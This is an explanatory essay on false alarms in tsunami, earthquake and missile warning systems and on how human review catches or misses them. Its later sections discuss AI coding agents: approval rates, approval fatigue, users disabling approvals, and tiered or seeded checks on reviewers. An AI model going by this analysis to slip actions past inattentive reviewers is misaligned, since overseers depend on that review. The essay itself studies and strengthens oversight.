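Acting first suits tsunamis because people can usually reverse the action. Evacuees can go home and operators can restart trains once they learn that it is safe. The sender of a provisional warning therefore has to say how sure they are and when the next update is due, and eventually has to announce clearly that the warning is over.

The first Cape Mendocino message met the first two requirements. It labelled the magnitude as preliminary, stated that no wave observations were available and said an update would follow within 30 minutes, though it took 35. A deadline lets a recipient tell a lack of news from a lost connection, because silence after the deadline no longer suggests that nothing has changed. But the message didn't give the probability of a dangerous wave, and neither does Japan's "Huge". American alert levels also don't provide this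 probability, which the cost-loss rule requires, because they depend on the expected impact and not on its likelihood.

The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2024) explicitly cancelled the warning and was marked as the last message. It included an instruction to stay out of the hazard zone until local officials declared it safe, because the centre cannot tell whether a particular beach or road is safe.

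JMA's international bulletins on Kamchatka had no such ending. The first and the fifteenth both contained the line "This will be the final bulletin unless", followed by the same conditions. The fifteenth came almost 20 hours after the earthquake and still forecast waves of more than 10 metres at Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky, with an arrival time from the previous day. Wave measurements appeared separately near the bottom, all from Japanese stations and none above 0.8 metres. A program that read only the forecasts would have treated the danger as unchanged. An expiry time on each forecast would prevent this without a further message.

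### Reasonable warnings and false data

The Cape Mendocino warning and ShakeAlert's 2025 Nevada alert were both false alarms, but they differ in what the senders could have known. One way to tell such cases apart is to replace any faulty data with the correct readings available at that moment and apply the same rule again. With correct readings from Nevada, ShakeAlert would have detected no earthquake and sent no alert. Correct data would also have produced no warning in 2018, when some phones displayed a tsunami test message as a real warning. With a correct magnitude for the Kamchatka earthquake, Japan's first alert would probably have been stronger.

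Cape Mendocino is a harder case, because its first magnitude estimate was 0.3 too high. If 7.0 would not have triggered a warning, that error caused the evacuation. The centre kept the warning in force after revising the magnitude to 7.0, but this doesn't show that 7.0 would have triggered one, because ending a warning requires evidence from the sea. Still, the sensors were working and recorded a real offshore earthquake, and an error of 0.3 is ordinary uncertainty for an estimate made within five minutes.

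False data calls for repairs and better checks on inputs, while a reasonable warning followed by small waves calls for faster measurements, narrower alert areas or a milder first step, such as Hawaii's watch. Raising the warning threshold because one reasonable warning proved unnecessary would increase the risk of another underestimate like the one in 2011.

What the sender has to tell people afterwards also depends on whether the earthquake was real. At Cape Mendocino it was enough to announce that the danger had passed. After the Nevada alert, that would have been misleading because there had never been an earthquake, and anyone who had recorded one in a database needed to delete the entry.

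## What human review catches and what it misses

Nobody reviewed the Nevada earthquake alert before it went out because there was no time. Missile attacks and distant tsunamis leave at least a few minutes, so a person can check the evidence before anyone acts. Officers on duty rejected false reports of a nuclear attack in the United States in 1979 and 1980 and in the Soviet Union in 1983. But people on duty caused the false alarms in Hawaii in 2018 and in Washington State in November 2026.

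### Test data on a live screen

In 1979, data from American warning satellites and radars went to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at the Pentagon could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with what those sensors had detected.

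On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on NORAD's live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false. But the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles, and both systems were working normally. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the contradictions within 60 seconds, and a conference of the command posts judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time to that judgment as eight minutes from when the test data appeared.

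A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less, so the check used up a good part of the time available. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown wrote his memo within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he also had an interest in reassuring people. The memo ends with points to stress if Congress, allies or the press asked questions.

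The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was running test software whose output somehow reached the live display, and calls the newspapers' story of a wrongly loaded tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. After the incident, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

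### A faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in a communications device began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes a series of false displays. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, it showed 2 missiles and then 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes, SAC had nevertheless ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as its duty officer was instructed to do at any indication of an attack. Twelve minutes after the first false display that morning,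 missiles also appeared on the Pentagon's screens, which at one point showed 220 as having already landed.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons applied only because this fault happened to produce random numbers. The 1979 simulation had looked like a real attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* points out, and had appeared at several posts at once, so only the comparison with the sensors exposed both errors.

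The alert lasted 33 minutes and continued long after the staff had stopped believing it. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the standing procedures, the conference also prompted Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post to fly. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

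NORAD installed software to catch the error if it came back. It then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the source, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. The new software did not stop them, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers eventually blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

The lasting changes gave reviewers better evidence. NORAD changed its line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and it added a display of its outgoing messages so that its staff could see, for the first time, what the other posts were receiving. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, records a new rule that SAC would not alert its crews until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or data had arrived directly from the sensors.

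Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse and an attack would have required many further decisions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argued that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the sensors would have detected real missiles while the screens showed a false attack. This was a realistic possibility, because on 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union had launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

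The senators also found "an air of confusion" at the command posts after staff had decided that the data was wrong, and worried that the same people might not have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Reviewers who have just dismissed three false alarms may be too quick to dismiss the next alarm.

### When the sensor itself is wrong

Direct sensor data is a good check on a faulty computer, but the sensor can be wrong too. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later said the experience made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

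On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the control centre for his country's new warning satellites when they reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

Petrov's reasoning is known mainly from interviews he gave years later. He said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so the lack of detections was weak evidence in the first minutes. Petrov had to decide before he had any strong independent evidence, and he later put his chances of being right at about even.

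The calculation for alarms and base rates suggests that he should have been more confident. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, the chance that such an attack would begin with exactly five missiles was 1 in 100, and the chance that the new system would falsely report five was 1 in 1,000. The odds of a real attack were then

(1/100,000 × 1/100) / (1/1,000) = 1/10,000

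These figures are invented, but the result stays small unless the satellites were extremely reliable or war already seemed likely. War seemed more likely than usual in September 1983 because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month.

Reviewers can judge a warning by what they expect an attack to look like, but this works only if the attacker behaves as expected. Similar reasoning from expectations helped Petrov reject a false alarm in 1983, but it also led the Japan Meteorological Agency to accept its low first estimate of the Tohoku earthquake in 2011.

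### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

Hawaii's emergency management agency was trying to run an internal drill when it sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state at 8:07 on a Saturday morning. The warning ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) attributes the false alert to human error and inadequate safeguards.

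Nicole McGinnis, an FCC official, told a Senate committee that the drill began with a recorded message that contained the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" but also the text of a live alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The employee who sent the alert later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. A supervisor should have been with him, but the drill took place during a shift change. The midnight supervisor had mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes earlier, and not in writing. The day supervisor assumed that the midnight shift would run the drill and was not in the room.

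The alert software required the employee to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he clicked "yes", according to the FCC's preliminary findings. The wording was the same for tests and live alerts. A prompt like this can catch a wrong menu selection, but this employee thought missiles were coming, so he had good reason to confirm. A prompt that described the consequence, such as a live alert to every phone in the state, would have helped only someone who knew it was a drill.

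McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because the sender was the only person on duty who had misunderstood. The procedure gave the others no chance to correct the mistake. Mobile carriers and broadcasters then passed the message on within seconds, and the alert systems give them no discretion to question whether an alert is a mistake.

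Thirteen minutes after the alert, the agency posted on social media that it was false, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction through the system that had carried the alert. The agency's checklist for the drill had no steps for correcting a false alert. The FCC recommended that at least two qualified people check any alert to a large part of the population, and that software keep tests separate from live alerts.

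### Washington's tsunami sirens, 29 November 2026

Washington State already had a rule of this kind when its coastal sirens went off by mistake on 29 November 2026. Its warning centre has at least two people on duty, and they are expected to read each tsunami bulletin together before deciding whether to sound the sirens.

An earthquake of magnitude 7.4 struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands at 7:08 that evening, and the National Tsunami Warning Center issued its first bulletin six minutes later. The centre did not include Washington in the warning area and said it was still evaluating the danger to other coasts. Staff at Washington's warning centre then activated all 121 sirens on the state's coast. Spokesperson Karina Shagren said the staff had the best intentions and had acted "before fully understanding the warning", according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false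 tsunami siren* (2026).

In Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000 people, traffic came to a standstill. One resident told KIRO 7 that she had heard of people driving the wrong way and fighting over places on the road (*False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities*, 2026). The county's emergency line received more than 900 calls in 90 minutes. Officials in Clallam County, farther north, learned of the alarm when they heard the sirens, and the sheriff's office posted an all-clear at 8:23.

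The upstream data in this case was correct, and the people reviewing it introduced the error. A simple program that compared the bulletin's warning area with a map of Washington would have kept the sirens silent. Human review usually serves to catch a fixed rule's errors, but a fixed rule can also catch a hurried reader's mistake. A siren system could require both checks and let a person override the program after stating a reason.

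The staff also had more time than they used. The state recently estimated that after a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, the first waves would take more than three hours to reach places such as La Push and Westport. Most of the Aleutians are farther away. Rereading the bulletin and telephoning the national centre for ten minutes would have taken about 5 percent of that time. The state's procedures prioritize sounding the sirens as fast as possible, which makes sense for an earthquake just off Washington's coast but not for one in Alaska.

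It is not known whether both people on duty read the bulletin. In The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026), Shagren said the state's after-action review was still examining whether staff had followed the procedures. By 7 December the state had made temporary changes but published no findings. If only one person decided, the case supports the FCC's advice. If two people misread the bulletin together, it shows the limits of that advice, because people reading the same text under the same pressure can make the same mistake. That would be a common-cause failure, like the shared communications fault in Nevada. A second reviewer adds more by reading the bulletin separately, or by calling the national centre, than by reading it alongside a colleague.

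### The strike on a school in Minab

The people who approve military strikes may also depend on data they cannot check. In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

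The cause is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India, Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

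These statements could all be true. If the target list described the school as a military site because nobody had updated it, the software could have processed the entry correctly and a human could have approved the result. Amodei's point about the final decision would then establish who was responsible for the approval, but we still wouldn't know whether that person could have discovered the error. A recent satellite image might have revealed the error, and so might the warnings that officials say were ignored.

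The pace also matters, since a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team would have had only that long for each target, but 20 teams working in parallel could have spent almost half an hour on each. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war, in which case the important question is whether anyone checked them again. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without the Pentagon's findings.

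### How often people approve an agent's requests

Requests for approval are the most common form of human review for AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission by default before changing a file or running most commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and it warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to them.

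The 93 percent approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests. A reviewer who read only every tenth request and approved the rest unread would approve 99.9 percent. Their approval rates would differ by less than one percentage point, even though the second reviewer would let through nine in ten of the harmful requests. Users might also refuse 7 percent of requests because they had changed their minds or preferred another method, and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

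The workload makes fatigue plausible. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check, its user spends an hour and 40 minutes on approvals. Spending three seconds on each request would cut the total to ten minutes, but three seconds is seldom long enough to work out what a command will do.

Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may well be a better use of users' attention when mistakes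 are easy to undo, as file edits usually are, but it doesn't help once a trade has gone through or a message has been sent.

Neither approach gives the user new evidence about the data. Suppose the Robinhood agent with the false price asks permission to buy. The customer reads that the stock has fallen far enough to meet the rule, and approves. The request accurately describes what the agent is about to do and why, but the price it relies on is wrong. The customer would have to look up the price elsewhere to find that out, and the agent is of little use to customers who do that for every trade.

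### What a reviewer needs

In 1979 and 1980, officers could check false missile warnings against sensor data that did not pass through the faulty equipment. Without that data, their experience would have been of limited use against a realistic simulation. An AI agent can give its reviewer a similar check by including a second source in its request, such as a quote from another provider, with the time of each quote. A longer explanation from the agent would not provide this check, because the agent would base it on the same data.

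Reviewers also need the power to stop an action they doubt. SAC's duty officer in June 1980 could doubt the display but had instructions to alert the crews anyway, and Hawaii's mobile carriers could not have stopped the alert even if they had known it was false. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who determine whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. Few of the officials they asked had studied the question formally, but none disagreed. An officer responsible for getting the bombers away in time has a strong reason to act early, which may bias the officer's judgment of the evidence.

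The time a review needs depends partly on what happens in the meantime. Starting the engines gave SAC a few minutes to check, with little downside. While its user looks at the evidence, an agent could likewise prepare an order or reserve a hotel room that it can cancel for free. If the provisional step is hard to reverse, like an evacuation at night, the review has to come first.

The missile-warning system kept its most senior reviewers attentive by consulting them very rarely. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences on unusual readings or changes to the sensors, about seven a day. They held another 147 on possible threats to North America, about two a week. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final stage, which includes the president. An agent's requests could go through similar stages, with software approving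 harmless actions and a person reviewing only those that are harmful or hard to undo. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to a restricted set of files and network connections cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's internal use. The software could still misclassify a dangerous action as routine and approve it without anyone seeing it.

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. For agents, some test requests should be based on a false price or an outdated record, because a reviewer who reliably spots a dangerous command may still approve an action that looks sensible but relies on bad data. The test requests must also be unable to reach the live system, a precaution NORAD lacked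 in 1979.

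## What happens when machines act on a false alert

At 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan to expect strong shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, the chain between Hokkaido and Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. JMA withdrew the warning eight minutes later. By then the alert had sounded on millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026), and an automatic system had stopped trains on part of the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka.

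The actual earthquake was much smaller. According to Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026), it struck near Kamchatka at about 12:38, about 160 km below the surface, with a magnitude of 6.9. The alert overstated the earthquake's energy by a factor of about 30,000. JMA had forecast shaking of up to intensity 7 in Hokkaido and north-eastern Honshu, but the strongest shaking recorded in Japan was intensity 1, in Hakodate, Hokkaido.

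### How a 6.9 became a 9.9

JMA's first statement, *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026), gave only the wrong location and magnitude. At a second briefing that afternoon, officials said the software had applied a magnitude formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan to one far away. It had also used one location to calculate the magnitude and another to forecast the shaking, although the two should always be the same. TECH+'s *気象厅、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026) reproduces a JMA map with stars marking the real earthquake and the two locations the software used.

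The location used for the magnitude was apparently too far away. 李 and 陈 (2026), in *错估震级9.9级 日本气象厅再开记者会解释*, cite a report by the broadcaster NHK that the system had placed the earthquake farther from Japan than it was, which may have inflated the magnitude. JMA's formula for S-waves at stations on land shows how large this effect can be. If the displacement and depth stay the same but the assumed distance changes from R₁ to R₂ kilometres, the magnitude changes by

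ΔM = (log₁₀(R₂ / R₁) + 0.0019 (R₂ − R₁)) / 0.87

If the waves came from 1,000 km away but the software used a distance of 2,000 km, it would calculate a magnitude about 2.5 higher than with the correct distance. Most of the increase comes from the formula's second term, which is based on waves weakening tenfold for every 526 km they travel, in addition to weakening as they spread out. This rate may be about right within Japan. Waves from distant earthquakes travel deeper in the Earth and lose less energy on the way, so the formula would probably overstate a distant earthquake's magnitude even with the right location. These distances are only an example, but errors of this kind can produce a magnitude of 9.9 without any faulty sensor.

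An inflated magnitude would have done less harm if the software had kept to one location. The formula compensates for distance, so it gives a distant source a high magnitude. When the software forecasts shaking from that same source, it reduces the shaking to account for the distance, and the result should be close to the weak shaking that the stations recorded. But the software apparently moved the 9.9 to a nearer source in the Kuril Islands and forecast the shaking from there. The magnitude still included the compensation for the longer distance, so the forecast shaking was too strong.

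JMA had an emergency fix in place by the next day, according to ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026), and finished the repairs by 17 November. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* describes two defects. One was a programming error that allowed the two calculations to use different locations. The other was a mistake made during an update, which meant the system failed to exclude earthquakes far from the stations when it calculated magnitude.

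The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) had introduced a safeguard of this kind after an earlier false alarm. On 30 July 2020, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Torishima, a remote island south of Tokyo. JMA's software placed it much farther north, off the Boso Peninsula, and then used a reading from an island station more than 800 km from that estimated location. It calculated a magnitude of 7.3, and JMA warned Tokyo and 14 prefectures, none of which recorded even intensity 1. JMA then limited the magnitude calculation to stations within 700 km of the source.

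News On Japan does not report whether the update disabled this limit or a later version of it. Either limit would have stopped the October alert, because even the southern tip of Kamchatka is about 1,200 km from eastern Hokkaido. The software would have had no station close enough to use, and so no magnitude to announce.

After a contractor's update caused a false warning in 2009, the Japan Meteorological Agency said that contractors would have to compare the software's behaviour before and after each change, and that its own staff would check the results. Such a comparison finds only the differences that the test cases trigger. If the tests consist of ordinary earthquakes near Japan, software that has lost its distance limit will pass all of them, because the limit doesn't affect how it handles those earthquakes. The tests need to include the recordings behind every earlier false alarm,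 since the safeguards exist to handle those cases.

### The false forecast in June

On 8 June 2026, JMA's system mistook an earthquake in the Philippines for a local one in Miyagi Prefecture, giving the agency a recent case to add to those tests. The system issued the false forecast at 8:45 a.m., about seven minutes after the real earthquake. Its last update moved the estimated source across the mountains to southern Akita and raised the magnitude from 5.4 to 5.7.

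The errors in June and October both occurred because the software analyzed waves from distant earthquakes with methods designed for local ones. In June it placed the earthquake far too close, so the formula compensated for little distance and gave a low magnitude. In October it apparently placed the earthquake too far away and got a high magnitude.

The June error attracted little attention because the forecast shaking, intensity 4, was one step too low for a public warning. The forecast went only to users of the Japan Meteorological Agency's more sensitive forecasts, such as factories. The agency announced the same day that it was studying better ways to recognise distant earthquakes, but four months later it had not solved the problem. An organisation that ranked errors by the harm the same fault could do with a slightly different earthquake would have put the June forecast much higher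 on its list than one that counted only the harm done.

### Why the 2016 limit did not apply

After the false magnitude 9.1 at Futtsu in 2016, JMA began capping magnitudes at 7.0 when only one station has detected the earthquake. A public warning requires detections at two stations, so the cap no longer applies by the time one goes out and could not have affected the October warning.

In August 2016 the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) said it would set an upper limit, based on what seismology considers possible, to keep the system from forecasting excessive shaking. That plan sounded broader than the cap JMA introduced that December, which covered only the single-station stage. A low cap makes sense only at that stage, because many real earthquakes exceed magnitude 7.0 and JMA has to be able to warn of them.

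A general limit of 9.5, the largest magnitude on record, would have been safe for real earthquakes but of little use here. If the software had cut 9.9 down to 9.5, it would still have forecast violent shaking over a large area. Cutting an impossible value down to a possible one also hides evidence of the error. It would be better to discard the whole estimate, including the location.

The timing was also impossible for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. By the relation between magnitude and duration that JMA used to set its cap, an earthquake that large would take about seven and a half minutes to finish rupturing, but the warning went out about two minutes after the real earthquake began.

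The Japan Meteorological Agency's second method, which relies on the shaking at nearby stations, could not lower the first method's forecast. According to a 2017 report to the expert panel, the agency planned to use whichever method's forecast was higher. This protects against missed alarms, because either method can raise the forecast, but not against a false alarm from one of them. If one method wrongly forecasts intensity 7, that forecast is used even when the other forecasts no shaking. The panel had warned that taking the higher value could make some forecasts worse, although it was thinking of shallow earthquakes directly below a station.

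JMA checks each estimate against stations near the supposed source, but here that check probably had no data to use. *【速報】マグニチュード9.9（M9.9）緊急地震速報 千島列島 気象庁から取消通知（筆者は初めて見た）誤報か？* (秋山, 2026), a blog post that relays the agency's first briefing, says that JMA cancelled the warning once it was clear that waves had arrived without strong shaking. An official added that the area had few stations.

Readings from stations in Hokkaido could have exposed the error sooner. The blog post includes screenshots of a public website that displays live readings from Japan's seismometers alongside the forecast. At 12:41:51, the predicted shaking had crossed Hokkaido and was reaching north-eastern Honshu, but the stations along its predicted path in Hokkaido were quiet. The system had issued its 22nd update by then, and by 12:46:29 it had issued its 36th, still with a magnitude of 9.9. A program that compared each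 update with readings from stations the predicted wave had already passed could have flagged the warning about six minutes before JMA withdrew it.

### Were the trains right to stop?

Central Japan Railway's earthquake protection system cut power to the Tokaido Shinkansen in both directions between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi. Metropolis puts the restart at 12:55, while the railway told FNN, a Japanese news network, that trains were running again at about 1 p.m. The halt therefore lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the timetable was still partly disrupted at 2:40.

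Stopping was the right response to the message that the railway received. If 30 trains with 1,000 passengers each stood still for 20 minutes, the passengers would lose 10,000 hours, worth about $115,000 at the $11.50 an hour implied by the tornado study. If a high-speed derailment would cost $500 million in deaths, injuries and damage, the cost-loss rule justifies stopping whenever the chance of preventing one is above about 1 in 4,300, or 0.023 percent. Up to March 2024, about four in five of JMA's public warnings had been right. Even if only one correct warning in a thousand came before shaking that would derail a train, the chance would be 0.08 percent, more than three times the threshold. My figures for trains and derailments are rough, but only a large error in them would change the conclusion.

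A more complicated rule might have avoided the halt. The supposed source was so far north that strong shaking would not have reached Yokohama until about 12:44, judging by the position of the predicted wave at 12:41:51. A Shinkansen train can stop from full speed in less than two minutes. The railway could in principle have waited until 12:42, seen that Hokkaido was not shaking, and kept the trains moving.

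I don't think it should adopt such a rule. Waiting is safe only if the alert gives the right location, and this alert got the location wrong. In October 2016, noise at Ashikaga corrupted the software's estimate of a real earthquake, which it placed hundreds of kilometres too far away. If it makes the same error with a nearby earthquake, a railway that waits will still have trains at full speed when the shaking arrives. It makes more sense to stop the trains at once and use the distant stations to decide when to restart them. That would have saved most of the 15 to 20 minutes without adding any danger in a real earthquake.

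The false alert also disrupted activities that no automatic rule controlled. Loudspeakers in the Tokyo ward of Nerima announced a major earthquake, and the chief cabinet secretary, the government's main spokesman, temporarily left a parliamentary budget committee meeting. 김 (2026), in *열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소*, reports that so many people went online that posts on the social network X temporarily failed to load and Yahoo's search service went down. Many of them were presumably trying to check the alert. An alert to millions of people can therefore overload the services they would use to check it, and an AI agent that planned to confirm the alert with a web search might have run into the same problem.

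JMA issued no tsunami warning or advisory. Japan's tsunami warnings normally go out about three minutes after an earthquake, so by 12:45 a downstream user had another good reason to doubt a magnitude 9.9 off the coast. The lack of a warning was not proof, because a deep earthquake may cause little or no tsunami.

### The phones that stayed silent

NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile carrier, failed to deliver the alert to its customers. The company first blamed a system fault, then explained the next day that its system had misread data that differed from what it had received before, ケータイ Watch reported. ケータイ Watch's *ドコモ、16日地震の「緊急地震速報」不配の原因を解消* (2026) reports that the company finished the repair at 7:04 p.m. on 17 October, about 30 hours after the alert.

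Docomo's customers missed the false alert because the software failed to process the message. It would have failed in the same way if a real warning had contained the same kind of data, so customers were lucky that the only alert they missed was false.

According to 日本時事新聞's *ドコモ端末に緊急地震速報が届かず* (2026), the communications minister said that Docomo had received data in a partly different format. If JMA had changed the format on purpose, Docomo's customers would probably have missed the next real warning too. If the faulty calculation had caused the difference, the fault might have blocked only alerts that were already wrong. The minister evidently did not want to rely on the second possibility, because he said the ministry would ask Japan's four other carriers to check their systems.

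Software needs a default action for messages it cannot fully read. For a public earthquake warning, discarding the message is usually worse than acting on it. Most warnings are right and taking cover requires little effort, so a carrier that can confirm the sender and the type of message but cannot read the rest could send a short general alert. A program that sells assets should stop instead, because a sale based on a misread number may be impossible to undo.

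A carrier could also find such faults before an emergency, but test messages normally contain only the values that the designers expect. If JMA's tests had included extreme magnitudes, unusual locations and every permitted variation of the format, Docomo might have discovered that its software could not handle some of them. However, test messages can also reach the public by mistake.

### Three programs that trusted their feeds

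The Shinkansen had only minutes to respond to a danger that could kill hundreds of people. Other programs' responses to false feeds have been harder to justify, because a quick, simple check would have caught the error.

| | Quakebot, 2017 | AccuWeather, 2018 | Moonwell, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | A notice of a 1925 earthquake, dated 2025 | A tsunami test message | A price of about $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200 |
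| **Rule** | Report significant earthquakes | Pass on official tsunami warnings | Let others take a borrower's security if it is worth too little |
| **Action** | Posted a news report | Sent notifications to phones | Released about 1,096 tokens |
| **Harm** | A false report of a major earthquake | Needless alarm on several coasts | Borrowers' losses and about $1.78 million of unpaid debt |
| **Missing check** | Is the date recent and not in the future? | Do the codes and the text agree? | Is the price close to the previous one? |

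Quakebot is a program at the Los Angeles Times that turns earthquake notices from USGS into short news reports. In June 2017, a researcher was correcting the recorded location of the magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara, California, on 29 June 1925. The change triggered a notice to subscribers, as if the earthquake were new, and a software error changed the year to 2025. Quakebot reported the earthquake on Twitter. The newspaper soon deleted the post and explained that the earthquake had happened in 1925.

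The remedy is to ignore old earthquakes, but a check that set only a maximum age would have failed. A program that accepts any earthquake less than one hour old will accept one dated eight years in the future, because its calculated age is minus eight years. The check also needs a minimum age, set slightly below zero to allow for clocks that disagree.

Quakebot also had time to look for other evidence. A magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara would have shaken Los Angeles, including the newspaper's own offices, within about a minute. A news report doesn't help anyone take cover, so the newspaper would have lost very little by waiting two minutes.

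### Test data mistaken for live data

AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, has an app that passes on official warnings. On 6 February 2018, 24 days after Hawaii's false missile alert, the National Tsunami Warning Center sent out a routine monthly test, and the app notified people on the US East Coast, on the Gulf Coast and in the Caribbean of a tsunami warning.

The two organisations disagreed about the cause. AccuWeather said that the message contained the word "test", but that the codes its software read were those of a real warning. The National Weather Service said it had coded the message properly, which would mean that the software misread the codes. In either case, software that also checked the text could have detected the mismatch between the word "test" and the codes it had read.

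That check might also block a real warning if it crudely searches for the letters "test", which also appear in "latest". When the codes and the text disagree, the safest course is to pass the message to a person immediately. There is time for this when the tsunami comes from a distant earthquake, but there may not be when the earthquake is nearby, and the software might then have to send the alert anyway.

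Japan marks its test messages in a field that programs can read. For tests in July 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency published a schedule that labelled each message as normal or a drill. It asked recipients not to display the drill messages to the public, and to pass this request on to any company they supplied with the messages. It also sent normal messages to announce the start and end of each test.

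The contents of the July test provided a further safeguard, perhaps by accident, because they were physically impossible. The test described a magnitude 1.5 earthquake in the Sea of Japan that produced intensity 3 at stations as far apart as Yamagata, Tokyo and Osaka, which no earthquake that small could do. A program that missed the drill label could still have rejected the message with a plausibility check. The simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 had no such protection because its designers had made it realistic.

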